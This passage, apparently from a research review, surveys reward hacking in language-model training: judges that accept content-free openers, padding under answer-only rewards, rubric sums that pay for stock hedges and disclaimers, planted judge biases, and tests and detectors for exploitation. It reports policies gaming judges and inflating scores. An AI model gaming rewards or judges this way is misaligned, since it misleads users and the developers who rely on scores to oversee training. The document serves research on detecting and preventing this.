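*EFRame* (2025) points out that even a small bonus for length or format can dominate a GRPO update, as the 0.1-point hedging bonus did in the earlier example.

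### When a judge credits the look of reasoning

A reward can favour the appearance of reasoning even when the developer only meant to reward right answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a failed training run revealed this. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each response with a reference answer and gave 1 point if they matched. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, little more than an opening line announcing a solution, but the judge consistently marked them as correct.

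This is staged reasoning at its most extreme, yet the judge accepted a single opening line. A judge that credits the look of reasoning encourages a model to write whatever the judge accepts, which is not necessarily something longer.

The researchers then gave twelve judges ten responses with no content, including generic openers and single punctuation marks, on five sets of questions. Since none of these responses contained an answer, every "correct" verdict was a false positive. The average false positive rate was 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 and 6.0% for o1. These models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures may not apply to judges used in 2026.

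To fix the problem, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary judgments from earlier research and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. None of the ten test responses was among the fragments. The last column below gives the highest rate for any response on any question set.

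| Judge based on Qwen2.5-7B | Average false positives | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on ordinary judgments | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on ordinary judgments and fragments | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the drop in the average came from ordinary training as a judge, and the fragments mainly reduced the worst case. Adding the fragments did not make the judge too strict with real answers, since its agreement with human graders was 0.90 with them and 0.91 without them (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement).

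Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Using a larger judge didn't reliably help either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined a low false-positive rate with good judgment, but the rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

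Hiding the question from the judge, leaving only the response and the reference answer, helped much more on mathematics than on general questions. Qwen2.5-72B's rate fell from 87.6% to 0% on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on NaturalReasoning, a set of general questions where judges often need the question to grade the response.

The fix applies only to the openings of responses. Zhao and colleagues suggest that signs of reflection, self-checking or backtracking later in a response might also mislead judges, but they leave this for future work. These signs are the most likely to matter in a reward for careful thought, and a rubric that lists them as criteria would reward them directly. More generally, rewarding reasoning for how it reads risks making it less informative about what the model is doing.

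### Longer reasoning without a reward for length

Longer reasoning often improves accuracy. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* trained Qwen2.5-32B with rewards for right answers and a basic format, but none for length. The model's responses grew steadily from around 500 tokens, and its accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 2.08% to 37.08%.

Yeo and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on longer examples. Llama-3.1-8B reached more than 70% on MATH-500 after fine-tuning on long chains of thought, but stayed below 55% with short ones. The long and short examples came from different models, so differences in quality may explain part of the gap.

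These gains do not mean that longer responses are more likely to be right. In the first of these studies, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 3,295 tokens in its correct responses to a set of MATH problems and 14,442 in its incorrect ones, probably in large part because hard problems lead to both long attempts and errors.

Accuracy can also improve without more visible deliberation. Yeo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 52.0% to 77.4%, while "wait", "alternatively" and "recheck" became barely more common, if at all. A smaller model in the other study improved from 28.67% to 39.33% on AIME 2024 while its responses became slightly shorter.

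Padding can arise even when training rewards only right answers. Yeo and colleagues trained two models this way after fine-tuning them on long chains of thought. Both models' reasoning grew until it reached the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell because many responses had no room left for an answer. The update rule may have contributed, since the researchers used OpenRLHF's PPO, one of the five implementations in which Liu and colleagues found the division by length.

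But even an unbiased update rule could train a model to write too much. Suppose a second check corrects one answer in 200, which raises the average reward by 0.005. If the developer hasn't penalized length, the extra tokens don't reduce the reward until the response nears the limit, so the model earns the most by including the check every time. This isn't reward hacking in the usual sense, because the extra text does make right answers slightly more likely.

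*Ring-Zero* reports that responses to simple questions the model got right on its first attempt kept getting longer throughout training. This growth would fit the explanation above, and the paper attributes it to the model learning that more tokens are a safer way to earn rewards.

Rewarding only the answer can also make responses shorter. When the audio study used ordinary GRPO, response length fell almost to zero, because the model could earn the reward without writing out any reasoning. How much a model writes therefore depends on the update rule, the task and the responses it starts with, as well as on the reward.

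### What length penalties cost

A length penalty gives a developer more control, but it can remove useful reasoning along with the padding. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.2 times the share of the available space used. A check that uses 30% of the space adds 0.06 to the penalty. If it raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, it adds only 0.05 to the average score before the penalty, so the model scores higher by skipping the check, even though it then makes twice as many errors. If the multiplier is 0.1 instead, the check adds only 0.03 to the penalty, and the model scores higher by keeping it.

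The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on how much the model needs its reasoning. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* warns of this trade-off but does not measure it. The model in the previous section that was trained on its own shortened solutions lost no accuracy, so the loss can be close to zero for some models.

*Learning When to Stop* (2025) found that a length penalty by itself could lead a model to shorten its reasoning at the expense of accuracy, even though the penalty was designed to prevent this. The model reasoned in internal states instead of words, and the penalty compared the length of each right answer only with that of other right answers to the same question. The penalties in each group averaged zero, so the model could raise the group's total reward only by getting more answers right. Accuracy may have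 suffered because a habit of brevity learned on easy questions carried over to hard ones.

A common response is to vary the length penalty with difficulty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies it only to right answers and makes it stronger on easy questions. A survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), describes another penalty that is more lenient on longer responses, which leaves room to work through hard problems. It also describes a method that rewards wrong answers for being longer. Like the reward that Yeo and colleagues designed, this could reward a model for padding its wrong answers.

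## Does scoring each trait separately with a rubric make the problem worse?

A reward can also encourage padding even if it doesn't measure length. Developers who want accuracy, humility and careful thought in the same answer often list them as criteria in a rubric and add up the points. In experiments on medical questions, adding up the points did more damage than having the judge read the same list and give one overall score. Those experiments did not examine hedging or other signs of humility separately, so they are only partial evidence that scoring each trait separately makes this problem worse.

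### How a sum rewards added sentences

With a verdict of 1 for each criterion the answer meets and 0 for the rest, the usual reward is

reward = Σ (weight × verdict) ÷ Σ weight

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take four 500 mg paracetamol tablets at once. Answer A is "No, never take more than two at a time." Answer B is "Yes, four is fine. I can't be certain, because people react differently. You could also consider ibuprofen." The rubric has three criteria of equal weight.

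| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the dose is too high | 1 | 0 |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 0 | 1 |
| Considers alternatives | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Answer B scores twice as high even though it gives dangerous advice. A model has to get the safe dose right to meet the first criterion. The other two only require something to be present, so a model can meet each by adding one sentence.

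Tripling the weight of the first criterion puts Answer A ahead, by 0.6 to 0.4. But adding Answer B's last two sentences to Answer A would still raise its score from 0.6 to 1, even though there is no real doubt about the dose. If the sampled responses all get the dose right, or all get it wrong, the added sentences determine the whole GRPO update, as the 0.1-point hedging bonus did.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical questions and rescored them with a typical rubric reward. Naming an item from the rubric without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than paraphrasing an answer changed it.

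### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Rubric training can fail because the judge credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or because the rubric leaves out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these causes by using different judges for training and evaluation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then evaluated it with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

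The exploitation rate tracks judge errors on criteria for which the policy has gained credit since the last checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. It is the share of that credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical / science | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
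| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the policy was therefore mostly learning how to get credit it hadn't earned late in training. Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, support this. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.28. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.32 and stayed there.

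The panel's remaining disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B are harder to interpret, because both agreed with human experts about equally well in a separate test, scoring about 80 out of 100. Some of the credit that the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved.

Both training judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36% of cases), treated something unstated as stated (35%), or accepted a related point in place of the required one (29%). A humility criterion could fail in the same ways. If it requires an answer to say what is uncertain and why, a lenient judge might accept "I can't be certain" on its own.

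A better judge can't correct for what the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and had the panel of three judges compare its answers with those of the original (base) model. Using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same judges preferred the base model on 78.4%. (Excluding ties, the figures are 86.3% and 82.2%.) When judging without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7.

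| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that criteria requiring something to be present carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria requiring correctness or the absence of a fault carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

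Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, are the closest parallel to hedging in this study. The model met 25.6% of the criteria for disclaimers before training and 60.4% afterwards, the largest gain of any category. The model had learned to add disclaimers, which are supposed to indicate safety, but the judges without a rubric rated its answers slightly less safe.

However, the ratings still relied partly on a rubric. The judges had to score five named qualities and were told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. The scale for factual correctness also counts false claims instead of measuring their share, so a longer answer scores lower even if its claims are just as reliable. Answers nearly tripled in length during training. When the model met more presence criteria on a given question, it made more false claims, but the share of its claims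 that were false was unrelated to the number of criteria it met. The extra errors may therefore come mainly from making more claims, though the reader still sees more false statements.

The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where judges without a rubric preferred the base model in 57% of decided cases. The paper links this to HealthBench's larger share of penalties, but neither the model's training nor the rubric-free ratings used those rubrics. A more likely explanation is that answers to these questions became only 1.7 times as long. Each training setup was run only once, so chance may also have contributed.

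### Planting a known bias in the judge

Ordinary judges have many biases at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting the bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge gives a clean score based on the rubric, and a second looks for a chosen marker:

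training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the marker is present, otherwise 0)

The markers were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each marker on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. They counted exploitation as starting at the step where the gap between the two scores had grown and the marker had become common among high-scoring answers.

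Exploitation appeared in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. The table compares when it started with how the marker related to quality in the first 60 steps. An odds ratio above 1 means good answers contained the marker more often than other answers did.

| Dataset | Marker | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | step 68 |
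| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | step 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | step 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | step 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 |

Within each dataset, the model began exploiting a marker earlier if the marker correlated with answer quality before training. This correlation, one of the three conditions for reward hacking described earlier, seems to speed up the hacking. But it isn't necessary, because the model eventually learned self-praise even though good answers contained less of it. With only three runs per dataset, the pattern could have other causes, such as how common each marker was to begin with.

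How easily the model could produce a marker also mattered. When the researchers directly asked the model for each marker, it succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for words, blessings and self-praise, but in only 66% for the format. The format was also the only marker that spread slowly once exploitation had begun.

Exploiting the bias reduced actual performance. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Clean training raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. Training with the other two biases produced scores of 43.2 and 44.4. On a separate instruction-following test, all three models that had exploited a bias on VerInstruct scored below the untrained model.

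None of the four planted biases was hedging or humility, and Mahmoud and colleagues planted no bias at all. A stock hedge is about as easy to write as a blessing, so these results suggest that a model would exploit a judge's bias toward hedges early wherever good answers already contain them. CHERRL could test this prediction by making hedges the marker. The experiment also provides little evidence about separate scoring itself, because the bonus goes to the answer as a whole and would work the same way with a judge that gives one overall score.

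### Rubrics that do mention uncertainty

A brief search found no experiment that trained a model on a rubric with a planted reward for hedging or humility. Two training methods come close, but they provide conflicting evidence.

*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) presents a method for training medical models with rubrics and reports an encouraging example. A user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. Before training, the model overstated the evidence and lost 10 points under a criterion against calling the tea as effective as antidepressants. After training, it avoided this claim and earned 8 points for saying that the tea is not enough as a standalone treatment and 7 for discussing clinical trials "while preserving uncertainty about treatment effects".

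These criteria are much harder to satisfy with a stock phrase than the criterion "acknowledges uncertainty", because they name the claim that deserves doubt and one of them penalizes false confidence. The paper presents the case as evidence that rubric training can reward calibrated hedging, but it is one example the researchers chose, and it doesn't show whether the model also hedged where it shouldn't.

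*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against the opposite risk, that captions will "game the judge through systematic hedging". Each caption may contain some hedges without penalty, and longer captions may contain more. Every hedge beyond that allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges reduce it to about 61% of its original value. But the penalty counts hedges without checking them against the image, so it also lowers the reward for a caption whose many doubts are all justified.

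HealthBench measures hedging in nine of the 34 general criteria that physicians agreed on. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared the verdicts of an LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on these criteria with those of physicians. The judge scored 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and the average physician scored only 0.66 against other physicians. Even experts often disagree about whether an answer hedges properly, which limits how reliable any reward for good hedging can be.

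### Better judges and changing rubrics

Replacing a weak judge with a strong one lowers exploitation rates. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it also reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But a strong judge costs more and doesn't fix the gaps in the rubric.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a change that takes fewer resources. At each training step, they remove a random share of the criteria from the reward and score all responses to the same prompt on the remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing on steps where that criterion is missing.

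The trained models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and a stronger judge that took no part in training checked them. For the largest model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, a set of questions about academic research.

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by the end of training, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak of 67.5% would have given a better score than continuing with dropout. Finding that peak normally takes an expensive outside judge, but Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper stopping signal, the self-internalization gap, which is calculated from the policy's own probabilities.

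There is also reason to doubt that dropout would prevent ritual hedging. Yang and colleagues show that removing criteria at random leaves each response's average advantage unchanged, apart from a scale factor that GRPO cancels. A stock hedge still earns points when its criterion is kept and loses none when the criterion is removed. The policy therefore still does best by hedging every time, and dropout can only make the training signal noisier.

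A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together. This matters for humility because one stock hedge might satisfy "acknowledges uncertainty", "avoids overconfidence" and "notes its limitations". If each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three disappear in only one step in eight, compared with half the steps when they are removed as a block. Block dropout improved results further at every model size and in both subjects.

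Changing the weights worked less well. Yang and colleagues tried an existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled responses differ, and the late score on HealthBench-Hard was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The method may have put extra weight on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins, so developers could combine it with any of these methods.

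### Groups and vetoes in place of a sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* changes how the verdicts combine. Its method, ProRubric, sorts the 20 to 30 criteria for a question into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets all of the group's criteria, so meeting an easy criterion can't make up for missing a critical one in the same group. Each group also has a failure clause. If an answer triggers it, for example by delaying urgent care, the answer earns nothing for that group, whatever else it contains.

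The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each case, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 general criteria from physicians, which training did not use. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and the figures for trained models are averages over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
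|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without vetoes | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The model trained with the sum improved in coverage, but its appropriateness fell by more than half. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the reply not bury the referral in text. The ProRubric model's reply was half as long and met both criteria.

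Limiting response length barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall. Giving critical criteria extra weight didn't help much either, as the paracetamol example would suggest. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Vetoes added 2.3 points, no more than the variation between runs. Their effect was clearer in the experiment with edited answers, where recommending a needless, risky test changed the reward by +0.3 points with the sum, −1.4 with groups alone and −5.8 with ProRubric.

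Every version trained by reinforcement learning still scored below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric sums its group scores, so the policy can still raise its reward by adding material across groups. Ordinary fine-tuning on responses that were each the best of six by rubric score reached 66.3 on appropriateness with similar coverage. The rubric may therefore be safer for choosing examples than as a reward to maximize. However, fine-tuning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's GPQA-Diamond score by 12 points, even though the training examples included science questions.

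Groups could make ritual hedging worse if the rubric requires doubt in every answer. Suppose all three criteria in the paracetamol example belong to one group, and the model already mentions an alternative. Adding a hedge then raises the expected reward by the model's chance of getting the dose right. The hedge adds 0.2 at a 20% chance and 0.9 at a 90% chance, so the incentive to express doubt is strongest when the model has least reason for it. If the criteria are summed instead, the hedge adds 0.33 in both cases. To avoid this problem, the criterion would have to specify what deserves doubt, or a veto would have to apply to answers that hedge on something well established.

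### One overall judgment or many separate ones

The last row of the table is the most relevant comparison with the sum for judging separate scoring. There, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Appropriateness was 36.7, compared with 26.0 for the sum, and coverage was slightly higher. With an 8-billion-parameter model the difference was larger, at 47.6 to 29.5. An overall score also did better in general conversation, but in science it recovered at most 3.2 points of an 11-point loss.

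A judge that assesses humility by reading the answer as a whole can at least look for connections between its parts, like those in the cardiologist example from Johnson and colleagues. These connections matter because whether a doubt is appropriate depends on the claim it accompanies, and considering alternatives is useful only if it can affect the conclusion. Scoring three traits separately gives the judge no reason to look for them.

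But the quality of an overall score depends on the judge's own priorities, which can be hard to see. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judges compare pairs of answers without a rubric. Each pair had one answer from the untrained model and one from the model trained on the sum. The table gives the share of decided pairs in which each judge preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
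|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Conversation | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions about the same answers, and scores on separate criteria showed why. Among the answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred from the trained model, at most 1% passed a criterion against repetition and unhelpful material, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently gave more weight to the added completeness than to the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. A developer with only one overall score would not see this trade-off or the judge's preference.

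Overall scores have failed in other ways too. The reward model that scored plain replies almost six points above hedged ones gave each reply a single score, as did the judge that accepted an opening line as a correct solution. Scoring each trait separately makes such failures easier to trace. Mahmoud and colleagues could find the sharp rise in safety disclaimers because the rubric scored disclaimers separately.

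Developers can keep this record and still avoid the sum by logging a verdict on every criterion but training on groups of criteria or an overall score. They can also add an overall criterion to the list. When the ProRubric researchers added one that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 with the sum and from 36.7 to 44.1 with the overall score. However, the judge applied this criterion crudely. A second judge reviewed a sample of the untrained model's answers that had failed it and found about half of the verdicts unwarranted.

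None of these studies compares separate and overall scoring on hedging, stated confidence or any other single epistemic trait. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides the nearest evidence. It uses a four-part score, and one part measures whether an answer separates supported claims from uncertain ones. On science questions, the average of the four parts fell by 12 to 13 points after training with the sum. The changes reported for the other three parts account for nearly all of that fall. By subtraction, the share of answers that separated the two kinds of claims changed by no more than about five points, so on this measure training with the sum neither taught the trait nor clearly damaged it.

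## Which tests tell a learned disposition from a learned signal?

One response can't show whether a model has a disposition or only produces its marker, so a useful test has to compare several. The simplest method is to change something that ought to matter, such as the answer the model is rating, and see whether the marker changes too. A developer can also compare a model with its earlier versions, its text with its activations, or its behaviour with its report of it.

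### Swapping the answer

A model's stated confidence should depend on the answer it describes. To test this, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, gave models the same question with different answers already filled in. They used up to 30 answers the model had produced for each TriviaQA question, and the four options for each multiple-choice question. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each confidence value after each answer, then measured how far apart the resulting distributions were using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that don't overlap.

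In both Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the divergences clustered near 0, so changing the answer barely changed the confidence. Confidence stayed high even when the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding.

The clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because two wrong answers should get the same low confidence, and with four options, half of the six possible pairs contain two wrong answers. Comparing a right answer with a wrong one is more informative. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) did this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability that the answer was correct.

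| Answer with higher confidence | Compared with | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Another model's wrong answer | 0.056 |
| The model's own wrong answer | Another model's wrong answer | 0.044 |
| Right answer in its standard form | Right answer in another accepted form (TriviaQA only) | 0.114 |

The models gave the right answer more confidence than the plausible wrong one in only about a third of pairs, the same confidence in 46%, and less in 22%. The way a correct answer was written affected confidence more than whether the answer was correct. Confidence did fall for absurd answers, averaging only 0.18 for an answer to an unrelated question, but it hardly fell for plausible errors, which is when a user most needs a warning.

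The models also favoured their own mistakes, although nobody told them who had written an answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-3B, whose confidence fell when the researchers replaced its wrong answer with a different wrong answer of the same type. Its confidence apparently depended on which answer it had committed to rather than on which was true. Confidence may also depend on who appears to have written the answer. According to Kim and Kang's summary of *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears in their own message than when the same answer appears in the user's message.

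A model's stated confidence may still be informative even if the model fails an answer swap. The model might state less confidence on hard questions, whatever answer it gives. Its confidence would then be lower when it is more likely to be wrong, but wouldn't fall when it got an easy question wrong. Kim and Kang's models also couldn't reason before stating a probability, so the results may differ for reasoning models.

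Anyone who can write the beginning of a model's reply can run an answer swap. Measuring the whole distribution also requires access to token probabilities.

Training can make confidence more dependent on the answer. The ADVICE method fine-tunes a model on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. Its loss pushes the two confidence distributions apart and favours higher confidence for the right answer. This raised Llama's AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.56 to 0.77 without reducing accuracy. When Seo and colleagues replaced the answer with padding, the trained model's confidence fell sharply.

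### Changing the evidence

Confidence should also respond to new evidence, including disagreement. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) tested this with models that answered questions about images, saw other opinions in a second turn, and answered again. A model could abandon a correct answer after seeing three identical assertions, yet no model's average confidence moved by more than 0.079 in any condition. In one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash's average confidence went from 0.982 to 0.978. This figure covers only 918 of 1,658 responses because the rest lacked a valid confidence value in at least one turn.

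A model that is 98% sure of one answer and then 98% sure of a conflicting one must have been badly overconfident at least once. However, average confidence can hide opposite changes, since confidence might fall when a model changes its answer under pressure and rise when it keeps its answer. Reporting the two cases separately would show whether users could detect a change of mind from the model's confidence.

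### Removing the hedge

To find out how much a grader pays for hedging, a developer can remove the hedges from a response, leave its claims in place, and grade it again:

hedge premium = grade with hedges − grade without hedges

Zhou and colleagues and Leng and colleagues did something close to this in reverse, by adding hedges or confidence scores to fixed replies.

The premium is most informative when the developer calculates it separately for right and wrong answers. Suppose one judge adds 0.1 points for any hedge, while another adds 0.1 for hedging on a wrong answer and deducts 0.1 for hedging on a right one. Model A hedges on twelve wrong answers and eight right ones, and Model B hedges on all hundred answers.

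| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge that rewards any hedge | +2 | +10 |
| Judge that checks the answer | +0.4 | −6 |

An average premium above zero therefore doesn't show whether a judge rewards humility or only its wording.

Removing hedges can also test the model itself. Readers would lose useful information without Model A's hedges, but nothing without Model B's.

Removing a hedge can change the claim. "It probably opened in 1869" is more modest than "It opened in 1869", so a lower grade for the second sentence may be fair. Rewording may also affect the grade by itself, so the developer needs a reworded control that keeps the hedges. None of the studies above applied the full test to a model trained on a humility rubric, where it would be most useful.

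The equivalent test for refusals is to make the model answer. Che and colleagues did this with the model that had stopped answering easy questions, and it still got nearly all of them right. Its refusals therefore gave the user almost no information about which questions it could answer correctly.

### Moving to a new domain

Seo and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, to see whether better confidence estimates carry over to unfamiliar questions. They compared ADVICE with ConfTuner, an existing method that fine-tunes a model's confidence using a version of the Brier score.

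| | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, MMLU | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B, ConfTuner | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mistral-7B, ADVICE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ConfTuner | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-9B, ADVICE | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

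After ConfTuner training, Mistral's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones on MMLU much better than before, as measured by AUROC. The scale of the scores did not carry over, so ECE alone would suggest that the training had no effect there. A developer could correct the scale with some labelled examples from the new domain, but rescaling can't improve how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones.

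The paper concludes that ADVICE transfers better than ConfTuner because it scores better on most measures, but three of the four measures depend at least partly on the overall level of confidence. On AUROC, ConfTuner did better in both models on MMLU and on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. In these models, making confidence depend more on the answer did not make it a better guide to which answers were correct on unfamiliar questions. Results for Llama favour ADVICE on every measure, but there the researchers used a publicly released ConfTuner model instead of training one on the same data.

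Another transfer test is to change the format of the confidence value. ADVICE trains models to state confidence as a letter or a single digit. When the prompt asked for a percentage instead, the trained Gemma still had a better Brier score on TriviaQA than the untrained model (0.164 compared with 0.270). That improvement might have disappeared if Gemma had only learned to write 5 instead of 9. At an accuracy of about 72%, stating the same confidence every time would score about 0.20 at best, so the trained model's percentages did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

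Transfer tests need no access to a model's internals, but they do need an answer key in the new domain.

### Comparing a model with and without the rubric

The tests so far examine a finished model. During training, a developer would like to know when the reward stops reflecting real improvement. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which requires no outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's system prompt and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions. They then measure how probable the policy finds those same responses with the rubric in view and without it:

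gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

Suppose the average log-probability per token is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it. The gap is −0.4, so removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 0.67. The gap moves towards 0 as the policy learns to write what the rubric calls for without seeing it.

In the four main runs, the gap correlated at 0.91 to 0.97 with the scores from the panel of three stronger judges. Any two measures that rise during training will correlate to some extent, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, its scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, even after the panel's scores had begun to fall. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's scores in every run. But 100 steps is four checkpoints, and each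 configuration had only one training run.

The gap can reveal that a policy is exploiting a weak judge, but not that the rubric is flawed. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Ritual hedging would probably go undetected for the same reason. If the rubric lists "acknowledges uncertainty", the policy is likely to add a stock hedge when it sees the rubric. Learning to add the same hedge without the rubric would close the gap and look like progress.

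### Reading the training logs

A policy that exploits its reward leaves evidence in its outputs. In the CHERRL test environment, researchers plant a known bias in the judge so they can check whether a detector can find when exploitation begins. Wang and colleagues used it to test an LLM agent that sees only the prompts, outputs, scores, rubrics and step numbers, not the clean scores or the planted bonus.

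The agent compares early outputs with late ones, proposes a shortcut that the policy might be using, and counts how often it occurs. It then searches the steps in between to find when the change began and checks the high-scoring responses there. If no explanation passes these checks, the agent doesn't flag a problem.

| Planted marker | Dataset | Reference start | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
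| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | step 68 | step 75 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | step 91 | step 86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | step 460 | step 454 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | step 116 | step 132 |
| Format | VerInstruct | step 301 | step 383 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | step 478 | step 482 |

The best version was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the slow-spreading format marker. The researchers considered any start for that marker between steps 301 and 443 plausible. General coding agents were off by 33 to 70 steps on average. Two monitors that looked at each step separately missed three of the six runs, which suggests comparing steps matters more than examining each one closely.

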